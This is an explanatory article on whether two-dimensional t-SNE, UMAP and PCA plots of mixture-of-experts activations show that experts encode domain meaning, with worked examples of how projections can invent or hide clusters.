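# Do plots of learned feature spaces show that parts of a model encode domain meaning?

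## What is claimed when a plot is said to show domain meaning?

A feature-space plot is a two-dimensional picture of activity inside a neural network. To make one, a researcher runs many inputs through the network and records the numbers that one layer or component produces for each input. An algorithm then plots each input as a dot, so that inputs with similar numbers tend to land close together, and the researcher colours the dots by some label. If the colours form separate patches, people usually take this to mean that the network, or some part of it, has learned to treat the labelled things differently.

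*UrbanMoE* (2026) contains a typical example. Its model predicts properties of city regions, such as carbon emissions, using several components called experts. Some experts serve a single task and others are shared between tasks. A figure shows the experts' outputs, with one colour for each kind of expert. Some colours overlap and others sit apart. The paper infers that the task-specific experts capture fine-grained features while the shared ones capture more general knowledge. *ME-Mamba* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2025) draws a similar conclusion about complementary roles from three clouds of dots plotted for a cancer-survival model.

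Plots that look alike can show different kinds of objects. In *Di-BM* (2026), each dot is an encoded input and its colour marks an expert. In *What Gets Activated* (2026), each dot is an expert, and a clustering algorithm produces the groups. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) plot words and image patches and colour them by source dataset. Only this last plot has labels that resemble subject matter. A plot coloured by expert can show that the experts differ, but showing that they differ by domain, such as law or medicine, requires further argument.

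### Activations, sub-models and experts

An activation is the vector of numbers that a layer or part of a network produces for one input. In a language model, the input is usually a token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The feature space is the high-dimensional space in which those vectors are points. In the larger of the two models that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes, a token's vector has 7,168 numbers, so the feature space has 7,168 dimensions. A projection maps these to the two dimensions of a plot, and the common methods are PCA, t-SNE and UMAP.

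A sub-model is any identifiable part of a larger model, such as a module or a branch. Most claims about domains concern the experts in mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model has many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a small learned selector, called the router, which picks a few experts for each token or image patch. This design is attractive because it limits computation, since the model can have a great many parameters but use only a small share of them on any one token.

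The layer works as follows. Let *h* be the vector that arrives for one token. The router multiplies *h* by a learned matrix *W*, which yields one score per expert, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers *p* that sum to 1. The layer keeps the set *T* of the *K* experts with the largest values, rescales those values so that they again sum to 1, and adds up the chosen experts' outputs with the rescaled values as weights:

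$$p = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh), \qquad g_i = \frac{p_i}{\sum_{j \in T} p_j}, \qquad y = \sum_{i \in T} g_i \, E_i(h)$$

Here $E_i(h)$ is the output vector of expert *i*, and *y* is the output of the layer.

If a layer has four experts with *K* = 2 and the router's scores are 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 and −1.0, the softmax gives about 0.64, 0.23, 0.10 and 0.03. The layer runs only experts 1 and 2 on this token, and rescaling gives them weights of 0.73 and 0.27. If expert 1 outputs (3, 1) and expert 2 outputs (−1, 2), the layer outputs 0.73 × (3, 1) + 0.27 × (−1, 2), or roughly (1.92, 1.27).

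Real layers are much larger. The bigger DeepSeek-V4 model has 384 routed experts per layer and uses six of them per token, plus one shared expert that processes every token, so 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters are active at a time. *GC-MoE K3* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Kimi K3 as having 896 routed experts, of which it selects 16, and two shared experts. Kimi K3's scoring rule differs slightly from the equation above, because the router adds a correction to each expert's score when it selects experts but not when it weights them.

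Two features of this design matter for reading plots. The model routes each token separately, so no expert receives a legal document as a whole. Also, a chosen expert may still output a vector near zero, as Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) point out in *The Expert Strikes Back*. If expert 1 in the example had produced (0.01, 0), it would have contributed almost nothing despite holding 73% of the weight.

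### What "domain" refers to

The word "domain" has no agreed definition. *What to do about non-standard (or non-canonical) language in NLP* (2016) calls it overloaded and notes that researchers use it for topic, genre, style and medium without much consistency. A survey of machine translation, *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation* (2021), separates provenance (where a text came from), topic (what it is about) and genre (its function, register, syntax and style). The claim that a plot shows domain *meaning* is about topic. It means that the model distinguishes law from medicine by subject matter, regardless of a text's layout or the archive it came from.

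In experiments, domain labels often record where a text came from rather than what it is about. *DEMix Layers* (Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues, 2021) presents a language model with one expert per domain and explicitly defines a domain as the source of a document. Its legal domain consists of 2.22 million US court opinions and its medical domain of 3.2 million full-text research papers, while commercial contracts count as a different domain from court opinions. A model that tells the legal and medical collections apart might be responding to subject matter, but it might equally be responding to differences in how judges and researchers write, or to how each archive formats its files.

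People do not find genre and topic easy to identify either. In *Can Humans Identify Domains?*, Barrett, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2024) had three annotators label each of about 9,100 English sentences for both. Agreement on genre, measured by Fleiss' kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.53 on single sentences and 0.66 on five-sentence passages. For ten broad topics it was 0.52 in both settings, and for a hundred narrower topics it fell to 0.42 on sentences and 0.38 on passages. Many single sentences had no identifiable topic. This is a problem for plots whose dots are tokens, where the word "the" is labelled "law" because it came from a file of court opinions.

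### Five claims behind one figure

A figure with well-separated colours can serve as support for any of five claims. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. **Visible separation.** Dots from different domains form separate groups in the plot.
2. **Separation in the feature space.** The activations form separate groups in the full space, before any projection.
3. **Semantic separation.** The groups differ because of what the inputs mean, and not because of format, source or some other surface trait.
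4. **Use.** The model's output depends on that difference in meaning.
5. **Location.** The dependence runs through the particular sub-model that the author names.

A caption such as "the experts specialise by domain" is a claim about where in the model domain meaning is encoded, while the figure above it shows that points from different domains are separated. Suppose a small model reads a document and answers "law" or "medicine". It has some attention layers, which move information between tokens, then a mixture-of-experts layer, then an output layer. A researcher feeds it a thousand court opinions and a thousand medical papers, averages the activations of one expert, expert A, over each document, and plots the 2,000 results. The points form two clearly separate clouds, and the researcher writes that expert A has learned the difference between law and medicine.

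The clouds may be an artifact of the projection. The 2,000 activations might form one continuous band in the feature space, with contract disputes at one end, drug trials at the other, and malpractice rulings and papers on forensic medicine in between. Some projection methods are designed to keep each point close to its nearest neighbours, even if that distorts longer distances. Such a method can split the band where it is thin, creating a gap in the plot that doesn't exist in the feature space.

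Even a real geometric gap between court opinions and medical papers may not reflect domain meaning. Court opinions are full of case citations, and medical papers have abstracts and a section headed "Methods". A network that detected only these formatting conventions would produce the same two groups. One could check by rewriting a ruling in the form of a journal article and seeing which group it joins. If it joins the medical papers, the separation is real but has little to do with law.

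If the rewritten ruling instead stays with the other rulings, and this holds over many such rewrites, then Expert A's activations do reflect subject matter, but the classifier may still not use them. In its training data, every court opinion contained a case citation and no medical paper did, so the output layer could have learned to rely on citations and give no weight to the activations that reflect subject matter. Such a model would classify a paper on asthma as "law" if a case citation were pasted into it.

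A model can also use a distinction that doesn't show up in a plot. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to compute two features of its input, one easy and one hard. It computed both perfectly on data it had not seen. Yet the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variance in the layer just before the output, and the hard one for about 5%, so a plot of the main directions of variation showed clusters for the easy feature and no clear trace of the hard one. The five claims therefore don't form a strict sequence in which each requires the one before it, and a plot without clusters is weak evidence that the model ignores a distinction.

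The remaining question is whether the distinction between subjects is located in expert A. Even if the classifier's answer depends on subject matter, the attention layers might have separated the subjects before expert A received anything. Its activations would then fall into two groups because its inputs already did. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, each layer adds its output to a running sum that later layers read, so the output layer could use the distinction without expert A, and deleting expert A would leave the accuracy unchanged. Attention is a plausible source of the distinction, since *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some capabilities depend on particular attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer.

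Dividing a network into parts also does not ensure that each part takes on a different function. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, gave each of two small modules its own handwritten digit to recognise, a set-up that strongly favours specialisation. The modules specialised only weakly even when roughly nine in ten of the possible connections between them were missing. This was a toy network, and large models may behave differently.

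Two kinds of experiment can help answer what a plot leaves open. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as the domain, from a model's activations while the model stays fixed. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about the property, but the model may not use it. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights, made to see how its behaviour changes. Deleting expert A is an ablation, the bluntest kind of intervention, and gives direct evidence about whether the model uses domain information and where that information is located. Lampinen and colleagues count a pattern of activity as a representation of something only if one can reliably decode that thing from the pattern and changing the pattern changes behaviour in the expected way.

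### Who needs which claim

Whether sub-models have describable functions matters a great deal to researchers who interpret models. Herbst and colleagues propose studying whole experts instead of single neurons, which would make large models much less work to analyse. This helps only if a short description can capture what an expert does, and whether "biology" or "law" is ever the right description is disputed.

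Engineers want to know which experts to fine-tune for a new domain, or which to prune from a model that will serve only one. Marsili and colleagues selected experts by domain and trained those, along with some shared parameters, while freezing the rest. They matched or slightly exceeded full fine-tuning on mathematics, medicine and remote sensing while updating between 21.7% and 47.0% of the parameters, and trained four times faster on average. For these purposes, engineers can tolerate some error about what the experts mean, because a poor choice reduces accuracy or wastes computing time, and they can usually detect that with a benchmark.

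The most demanding use of a claim about location is to remove one domain's knowledge from a model, such as knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. For this to work, an identified part of the model must hold that knowledge, and no other part can hold it too. Developers who attempt this have generally created such a part rather than relied on finding one. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, reserved certain parameters for biology from the start of training so that they could erase them afterwards. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, began with finished mixture-of-experts models, where they think hazardous and general knowledge are mixed across the same parameters. They added new experts, trained the models so that the hazardous knowledge collected there, and then removed those experts. In one model,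 this lowered accuracy on a test of hazardous biology by 48.4 points and changed accuracy on a test of general knowledge by less than 3 points.

Even so, some of the hazardous knowledge remained in the original experts and in shared parameters that the relocation had not changed, and the method needs a further clean-up step to deal with it. A developer who deleted an existing expert because its dots formed a separate cluster on a plot would have much less reason to think the knowledge was gone.

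## How does a feature space become a two-dimensional plot?

Two dimensions cannot hold all the information in a space of several hundred, so every projection method discards some of it, and the choice of method can determine whether clusters appear at all. In *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data*, de Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn each of 485,900 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia into a vector of 768 numbers, then projected the same vectors with six methods. The t-SNE and UMAP plots contained many clusters that matched topics such as video games and mathematics, while the PCA plot was a fuzzy cloud.

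### PCA

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the points vary most and plots the points along the top two. It starts by subtracting the average activation from every activation vector, which centres the cloud of points on zero. It then computes the covariance matrix, which records how strongly each pair of coordinates varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix are perpendicular directions, called principal components, and the eigenvalue λ of each component equals the variance of the points along it. The two components with the largest eigenvalues become the axes of the plot:

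$$z_1 = v_1 \cdot (x - \bar{x}), \qquad z_2 = v_2 \cdot (x - \bar{x}), \qquad \text{share of variance kept} = \frac{\lambda_1 + \lambda_2}{\lambda_1 + \dots + \lambda_D}$$

Here *x* is an activation vector, $\bar{x}$ is the average, $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the first two components, and *D* is the number of dimensions.

The share of variance kept is often small. For the Wikipedia paragraphs it was 6.6%. If the variance had been equal in all 768 directions, any two would have kept only 0.26%, so the top two do stand out, but the plot still omits more than 90% of the variance. The share was 5.8% for a set of human genotypes and 49.1% for cells from the mouse brain. The mouse figure overstates how much of the original variance the plot keeps, because the researchers had already reduced tens of thousands of gene measurements to 50 components, and 49.1% is a share of the variance in those 50. De Bodt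 and colleagues recommend printing the share on each axis, as in "PC1 (13%)". Readers also need to know what preprocessing came first.

PCA can bring points closer together than they are in the feature space, but it cannot push them further apart, so two groups separated by an empty band in a PCA plot are also separated by one in the feature space. Overlap in the plot is much weaker evidence that the groups overlap in the feature space. In the genotype data, one group of people overlapped others in the first two components but separated from them along the third, which is why researchers often plot several pairs of components. Similarly, a plot of the main components did not show the hard feature in Lampinen and colleagues' small network. PCA has no random element when computed exactly, so the same data always give the same plot, except that an axis may be mirrored.

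### t-SNE

The method called t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, comes from van der Maaten and Hinton (2008), in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE*. It gives up on preserving large distances and aims to keep near neighbours near. It begins by converting distances in the feature space into affinities, which are probabilities that one point would pick another as its neighbour. (They have nothing to do with the router's probabilities, although the usual letter for both is *p*.) The affinity of point *j* to point *i* is

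$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i - x_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(-\lVert x_i - x_k \rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2)}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is a scale that the algorithm sets separately for each point.

Suppose a point has only three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 5, and its scale is 1. The three exponentials are about 0.607, 0.135 and 0.0000037. Dividing each by their sum gives affinities of about 0.82, 0.18 and 0.000005. If the third neighbour were at distance 50, its affinity would drop to practically zero, and the other two would stay the same to five decimal places. The rest of the algorithm uses only the affinities, so it has practically no information about how far away a distant point is.

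Adding the same amount to every squared distance leaves the affinities unchanged. Neighbours at distances 10.05, 10.20 and 11.18, which are all roughly equally far away, would therefore have the same three affinities as neighbours at 1, 2 and 5. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) uses this property to prove results about misleading plots.

The user controls the scales through a setting called perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. Formally, it is 2 to the power of the entropy, in bits, of the point's affinities. In the example it is about 1.6. If the user set it to 2.7, the algorithm would search for the scale that gives this value, which is roughly 3, and the affinities would become 0.47, 0.40 and 0.12. So perplexity determines which distances count as far. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical values.

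t-SNE gives every point the same perplexity, so it uses smaller scales for points in denser regions. This removes most of the information about how spread out a cluster is. *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* (Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson, 2016) plots two clusters, one ten times as dispersed as the other, and they come out about the same size.

The algorithm next averages the affinities in both directions, $p_{ij} = (p_{j|i} + p_{i|j})/2n$ for *n* points, so that even an outlier has some influence on the layout. It also needs affinities between the dots in the plot, at positions *y*, and for these it uses a different formula:

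$$q_{ij} = \frac{(1 + \lVert y_i - y_j \rVert^2)^{-1}}{\sum_{k \neq l} (1 + \lVert y_k - y_l \rVert^2)^{-1}}, \qquad \text{loss} = \sum_{i \neq j} p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

t-SNE uses a different formula for the dots because a plane has too little room. In ten dimensions, eleven points can all be the same distance from one another, but in a plane only three can. An earlier version of the method used a bell curve for the dots as well, and many weak attractions between moderately distant points crushed the clusters together in the middle. The formula for $q_{ij}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which falls off much more slowly. Two dots whose affinity is a hundredth of the maximum would sit about 2.1 units apart under the bell curve and about 10 under the t-distribution. This formula therefore creates some of the white space in a t-SNE plot.

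The loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It penalises some errors much more than others. Counting only the example point's own affinities, for simplicity, the loss is about 0.01 if the plot puts its three neighbours at distances 0.5, 2.1 and 10. Moving the far neighbour out to 20 lowers the loss by less than 0.01, while bringing it in to 2, where it doesn't belong, raises the loss to about 0.19. Moving the nearest neighbour out to 10 raises the loss to about 2.0. Minimising the loss therefore strongly favours keeping true neighbours together. It favours separating points that are far apart in the feature space less strongly, and puts almost no weight on getting the distances between them right.

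To minimise the loss, the original algorithm scatters the dots randomly in a tiny cloud, then moves them down the gradient in 1,000 steps. For the first 50 steps it multiplies every $p_{ij}$ by 4, which is called early exaggeration. The $q_{ij}$ must still sum to 1, so they cannot match the enlarged $p_{ij}$, and the largest affinities dominate. Clusters contract into clumps with empty space around them, so they can move past one another into a better arrangement before the algorithm restores the original $p_{ij}$.

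### UMAP

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018), in *UMAP*, derive their method from topology, but what it computes is the layout of a weighted graph. The algorithm links each point to its *k* nearest neighbours, where *k* is the setting `n_neighbors`, and gives the link from point *i* to neighbour *j* the weight

$$w_{i \to j} = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\; d_{ij} - \rho_i)}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the two points and $\rho_i$ is the distance from *i* to its nearest neighbour. The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the *k* links sum to $\log_2 k$. For neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 5, with *k* = 3, the weights are 1, 0.51 and 0.07. The nearest neighbour always gets a weight of 1, however far away it is, so UMAP also loses most of the information about density. The algorithm then merges the two directions of each link into one weight, $w_{ij} =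 w_{i \to j} + w_{j \to i} - w_{i \to j}w_{j \to i}$. Pairs with no link get a weight of 0.

In the plot, two dots at distance *r* have similarity $s = 1/(1 + a r^{2b})$. The constants *a* and *b* depend on the setting `min_dist`, which controls how tightly dots can pack. According to the 2018 paper, the algorithm makes the similarities match the weights by minimising a cross-entropy:

$$-\sum_{i<j} \left[ w_{ij} \log s_{ij} + (1 - w_{ij}) \log(1 - s_{ij}) \right]$$

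The first term pulls linked dots together and the second pushes unlinked dots apart. Computing the second term for every pair would be slow, so each time the software pulls a linked pair together, it pushes one of the two away from only a few randomly chosen dots, five by default. Damrich and Hamprecht (2021), in *On UMAP's true loss function*, worked out that this shortcut changes what the algorithm minimises. Up to a constant factor, the loss it actually optimises is

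$$-\sum_{i<j} \left[ w_{ij} \log s_{ij} + \frac{(c_i + c_j)\,m}{2n} \log(1 - s_{ij}) \right]$$

where $c_i$ is the sum of point *i*'s weights, *m* is the number of random dots per pull, and *n* is the number of points.

The repulsion in this version is far weaker. For the thousand court opinions and thousand medical papers of the earlier example, with the default *k* = 15, each $c_i$ is about 3.9 and the factor in front of the repulsion term is about 0.01, whereas in the published loss it would be 1 for nearly all pairs. The best similarity for a linked pair is then $w/(w + 0.01)$, so links with weights of 1, 0.51 and 0.07 have targets of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.88. These targets are so similar that the graded weights are reduced almost to a yes-or-no record of which documents are neighbours.

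Damrich and Hamprecht tested this on worm cells by reversing the weights, giving the largest to the furthest of a point's *k* neighbours. The plot looked much the same, if not better. They also found that a group of cells with visible width in a PCA plot shrank nearly to a line under UMAP, because UMAP pulls every linked pair almost as close together as possible. *From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (2022) reports that using the published loss in practice produces too much repulsion, so restoring it would not be an improvement.

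Of the two main settings, `n_neighbors` matters more to what a plot can be evidence for. Small values show fine detail and tend to break the data into many small pieces, while large values show broad structure and blur the detail. McInnes and colleagues regard the other setting, `min_dist`, as essentially aesthetic. Lowering it makes clusters look denser and more distinct without changing the neighbour graph.

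### Reading the layouts

De Bodt and colleagues measured what share of each point's ten nearest neighbours in the original space were still among its ten nearest in the plot, and how well distances in the plot correlated with distances in the original space. Across four data sets, t-SNE preserved neighbours best, while PCA and a related method that tries to preserve all distances did best on the distance correlation. UMAP clusters are usually more compact than t-SNE clusters, with more white space between them, because UMAP's attraction between points is stronger relative to its repulsion. In both methods, the size and density of clusters and the gaps between them are unreliable guides to the feature space. De Bodt and colleagues advise leaving tick marks off the axes to discourage readers from measuring the plot.

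In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) compared these properties with the tasks people use the plots for. Drawing on earlier evaluations, they judge both methods suitable for finding a point's neighbours, clusters and outliers, though Bergam and colleagues dispute that t-SNE is suitable for finding outliers. They judge both methods unsuitable for comparing distances or densities, and for judging how distinct colour-coded classes are, which is what a reader does with a plot coloured by domain. Of the 136 papers that Jeon and colleagues reviewed, 44% gave no reason for their choice of projection method.

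The relative position of clusters depends heavily on where the dots start. UMAP had a reputation for preserving the broad arrangement of data better than t-SNE, but the software people had compared started t-SNE from random positions and UMAP from Laplacian eigenmaps, a layout computed from its neighbour graph. In *Initialization is critical for preserving global data structure in both t-SNE and UMAP*, Kobak and Linderman (2021) ran both methods from both kinds of start on three sets of 320,000 to 820,000 cells. They measured how well plotted distances correlated with the original distances, and how well the layout of a random subsample of 200,000 cells correlated with the layout of the full set.

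| Method and starting positions | Distances preserved | Layout reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| t-SNE, random | 0.18 to 0.36 | 0.06 to 0.33 |
| t-SNE, PCA | 0.28 to 0.66 | 0.92 to 0.98 |
| UMAP, random | 0.14 to 0.41 | 0.21 to 0.24 |
| UMAP, Laplacian eigenmaps | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.98 |

t-SNE and UMAP both did poorly from random starting positions and much better from informed ones. Each step mainly pulls close neighbours together, so a bad overall arrangement at the start tends to remain at the end. When Kobak and Linderman projected points from a slightly noisy circle, both methods recovered the circle from an informed start, but from random starts t-SNE produced a knot and UMAP produced a torn tangle.

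Kobak and Berens (2019), in *The art of using t-SNE for single-cell transcriptomics*, found that the arrangement of clusters in standard t-SNE often depends strongly on the random seed. In a plot of domains, the seed may therefore determine whether law appears beside medicine or on the opposite side of the page. Most t-SNE software now starts from PCA, according to *Calibrating dimension reduction hyperparameters in the presence of noise*, but older plots may not have, and many captions don't mention the starting positions. Even from a fixed start, UMAP varies somewhat between runs because it samples at random. Authors who rely on a layout should report the starting positions and show that the pattern recurs under several seeds.

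### Choices made before projection

Much of what appears in a plot depends on choices the researcher makes before running any of these algorithms. The researcher has to choose a layer and a place within it. For an expert in a mixture-of-experts model, the candidates include the vector that enters the layer, the expert's output, that output multiplied by the router's weight, and the running sum after the layer has added its contribution. The running sum contains everything that earlier layers added, so clusters in it are weak evidence about the expert. The researcher also has to choose which tokens to include. If the plot includes only the tokens that the router sent to the expert, the router has already selected the points. Running the expert on all tokens avoids this but produces outputs that the model never uses.

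A dot can represent one token or the average over a sentence or document, and averaging can separate domains whose single tokens overlap. Suppose activations from legal and medical tokens differ along some direction by half a standard deviation. The two groups would mostly overlap. If tokens varied independently, averaging over 400 of them would shrink the spread by a factor of 20, so the same difference would equal ten standard deviations of the averages. Real tokens in a document are not independent, so the effect is smaller, but a plot of averages can still show two separate clusters when it is hard to tell the domain from any single token's activation.

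Normalisation can matter as much. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a standard deviation of 100 and the rest have a standard deviation of 1, the first principal component is that one coordinate and accounts for about 93% of the variance. Rescaling every coordinate to the same spread removes this effect but also inflates coordinates that contain mostly noise. It is also common to scale each vector to length 1 or to compare vectors by cosine, which depends only on direction and gives much the same result. An expert output of (0.01, 0), which contributes almost nothing to the layer, then counts as much as one of (3, 1). *Preserving global structure*, a documentation page for the t-SNE program openTSNE, gives an example in which points of one colour appeared at both the top and the bottom of the standard plot. Starting from PCA brought points of the same colour closer together, and combining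 that start with cosine distance worked better still.

Many researchers also run PCA before t-SNE or UMAP to save time and reduce noise. Van der Maaten and Hinton kept 30 components. De Bodt and colleagues warn that PCA can affect the result, especially when it discards a large share of the variance. If a distinction between domains accounts for little variance, PCA could remove it before t-SNE or UMAP runs.

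The effect of a setting depends on the sample size. When Wattenberg and colleagues plotted three clusters of 50 points each, two of them much closer to each other than to the third, a perplexity of 50 showed the spacing well. With 200 points per cluster, none of the perplexities they tried showed it well. Kobak and Berens found a perplexity of about 1% of the sample size useful for cell data. For the Wikipedia paragraphs, that would be nearly 4,900, about a hundred times the top of the usual range. McInnes and colleagues urge care when using UMAP on fewer than 500 points, because its approximations work less well there, and on small noisy samples, because it tends to produce apparent structure from noise.

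Labels are usually used only to colour the dots after the algorithm has placed them, but some methods also use labels to place the dots. Linear discriminant analysis, for example, finds the directions that best separate the labelled classes, so any separation between colours in its plots is partly due to the method itself.

Finally, the researcher decides which groups to project together. Positions on maps from separate t-SNE or UMAP runs can't be compared, since rotating a layout does not change its loss. Projecting the groups jointly puts them on one map, but each group then affects how the others appear. For example, if computer code is added to a PCA plot of court opinions and medical papers, the main direction of variation may become the difference between code and prose, and the separate clouds of law and medicine may merge.

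## Can the plot invent clusters or hide real distinctions?

Arora, Hu and Kothari (2018) proved that t-SNE shows the clusters in a feature space if they are roughly spherical and far enough apart. Each cluster has a typical squared distance *b*. At least 51% of the cluster must lie within squared distance *b* of any given member, and no two members may be much closer together than that. A constant γ sets how much closer they may be, and also how far apart the clusters must be. Any two points from different clusters must have a squared distance of at least (1 + γ log *n*) times the larger *b*, where *n* is the total number of points. For a thousand court opinions and a thousand medical papers, with γ = 1, that factor is 8.6. If every pair meets these conditions, t-SNE will very probably draw law and medicine as separate groups.

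Linderman and Steinerberger (2019) instead place a condition on the affinities. Any two points in the same cluster must have an affinity of at least 1/(10*n*) divided by the cluster's size. In the example, this minimum is a fifth of the average affinity over all pairs. With suitable settings, each cluster then shrinks exponentially fast in the plot until it is smaller than a fixed size.

Real data rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, checked them on data sets with known clusters. In a standard collection of handwritten digits, 48% of the pairs within a cluster failed the affinity condition, and so did some pairs in a data set that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an illustration. None of the data sets met the separation condition for any γ. That condition fails if even one malpractice ruling resembles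 a medical paper. t-SNE often separates the digits anyway, so the theorems help to explain why the method works but do not guarantee that any particular plot is accurate.

They also predict the plot from clusters in the feature space, while a reader wants to learn about the feature space from the plot.

### Weak clusters that look strong

Bergam and colleagues proved that the reverse inference fails, at least for the strength of clusters. Their proof uses the invariance mentioned earlier. If every squared distance grows by the same amount *C*, the extra term comes out as a common factor above and below the line, and cancels:

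$$\frac{e^{-(d_{ij}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_{k} e^{-(d_{ik}^2 + C)/2\sigma_i^2}} = \frac{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2}\; e^{-d_{ij}^2/2\sigma_i^2}}{e^{-C/2\sigma_i^2} \sum_{k} e^{-d_{ik}^2/2\sigma_i^2}} = p_{j|i}$$

In the earlier example of neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 5, adding 100 to the squared distances shrinks each exponential by a factor of about 5 × 10²¹ but doesn't change their proportions. The perplexity is also the same, so the algorithm sets the same scale, and every arrangement of dots has the same loss for both data sets.

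The clusters themselves can be very different. Take two clusters in which the squared distance is 1 between points in the same cluster and 25 between points in different clusters. The silhouette score, which compares a point's distance to its own group with its distance to the nearest other group, is (5 − 1)/5 = 0.80. As *C* grows, the score falls towards zero:

| Added to every squared distance | Distance within clusters | Distance between clusters | Silhouette score |
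|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 10.05 | 11.18 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 100.005 | 100.125 | 0.001 |

All three data sets have the same t-SNE plots at every perplexity. Every distance can grow at once if each point gets an extra coordinate of its own, which is zero for all the other points. If each point's value on its own coordinate is the square root of *C*/2, the squared distance between every pair of points increases by exactly *C*. The resulting *n* points need at most *n* − 1 dimensions in total, so such a version of the 2,000 documents fits easily in a feature space with 7,168 dimensions.

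Bergam and colleagues built an impostor of this kind from measurements of 2,638 blood cells. They shrank the squared distances and then added 1 to each, which left every cell almost equally far from every other. The real cells and the impostor had almost indistinguishable t-SNE plots. UMAP is not exactly invariant, but the shift in the example would change the neighbours' weights in its graph only slightly, from 1, 0.51 and 0.07 to 1, 0.57 and 0.01. When the researchers ran UMAP on both sets of cells, the clusters looked much the same but were in different places. Running PCA first also breaks the exact invariance of t-SNE, but in their tests on simulated data, data sets with very different cluster strengths still produced similar plots.

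The invariance makes t-SNE robust to independent noise in many dimensions, which adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance. The impostor also preserves the order of the distances, so each cell keeps the same nearest neighbours. A plot of law and medicine could therefore show correctly that most documents have neighbours from their own domain, but it would not show whether the gap between domains is large compared with the spread inside each one. The claim that a model "sharply distinguishes" two domains is about that gap.

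The same property makes t-SNE amplify tiny differences. Bergam and colleagues took 200 equidistant points, changed the squared distances by no more than 1%, and got strikingly different plots depending on the changes. They proved that if t-SNE can settle on a layout for some data set, it can settle on the same layout for points that are arbitrarily close to equidistant. If such small differences are only noise, the clusters in the plot are, for practical purposes, invented.

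### False gaps, stray points and outliers

t-SNE can also open a gap in data that are continuous. *Assessing and improving reliability of neighbor embedding methods* (2024) explains how, using a device called a leave-one-out map. The existing dots stay fixed, and the map gives the position where the algorithm would put one additional input. When this input moves at a steady speed from the centre of one cloud of points to the centre of an overlapping one, its dot can stay with the first cluster for a while and then jump to the second. A ruling halfway between law and medicine would then appear inside one of the two clusters, and the space between them would stay white. At other settings the dot moves in fits and starts, because the loss has many local minima, and a single cloud breaks up into small clusters that have no counterpart in the data.

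A single added point can also make real clusters disappear from a plot. Bergam and colleagues drew 400 points from two clouds in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE separated the clouds. When they added one point at the mean of the data, the two clusters disappeared. This happens because, in so many dimensions, the centre is much closer to each point than the points are to one another. If every coordinate has a variance of 1, two members of a cloud are typically at a squared distance of about 4,000, while each is only about 2,000 from the cloud's centre. The added point becomes the nearest neighbour of most of the others and takes much of the affinity that t-SNE would otherwise assign to their other neighbours. The effect persisted with 5,000 points. UMAP was less sensitive to one such point, but several could change the shape of its clusters considerably.

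The researchers also tried this on text, using RoBERTa, a language model, to encode 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. They then added 220 points designed to blur the topics, which could halve the silhouette score of the articles in the t-SNE plot. Because they chose the points for this purpose, the experiment is evidence of how fragile a plot can be, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary plots fail.

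Adding 1,100 extreme outliers to the same articles did no such damage, but only because t-SNE placed them in the existing clusters. A point's affinities must sum to 1, so even a very remote point has neighbours that attract it. Bergam and colleagues measured how extreme an outlier is by dividing the width of the gap around it by the diameter of the remaining data. They proved that this ratio cannot exceed about 3.3 in a large t-SNE plot, whatever it is in the feature space, and in practice they seldom saw it above 0.2. When they plotted 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the fraudulent records with the others, while PCA kept most of them apart.

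This evidence counts against Jeon and colleagues' view that t-SNE is suited to finding outliers. They based that view largely on a user study in which people identified outliers more accurately with t-SNE and UMAP than with PCA. The conflict may come partly from different definitions of an outlier. In such studies, people often have to decide whether a dot belongs to a cluster, which does not require knowing how far away it is. But t-SNE fails even that test in the fraud example. A few patents among the court opinions might likewise end up at the edge of the legal cluster, even if the model represents them very differently.

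### Clusters that do not appear

t-SNE can miss clusters without any sabotage. Yang and colleagues collected five data sets, including radar measurements of forests, single-cell data and simulated particle collisions, in which most strong similarities were between members of the same cluster. They used these similarities as the input to t-SNE, so the algorithm had the information it needed. Three of the plots looked like a diamond full of tiny fragments, one like a ball and one like a tangle of hair.

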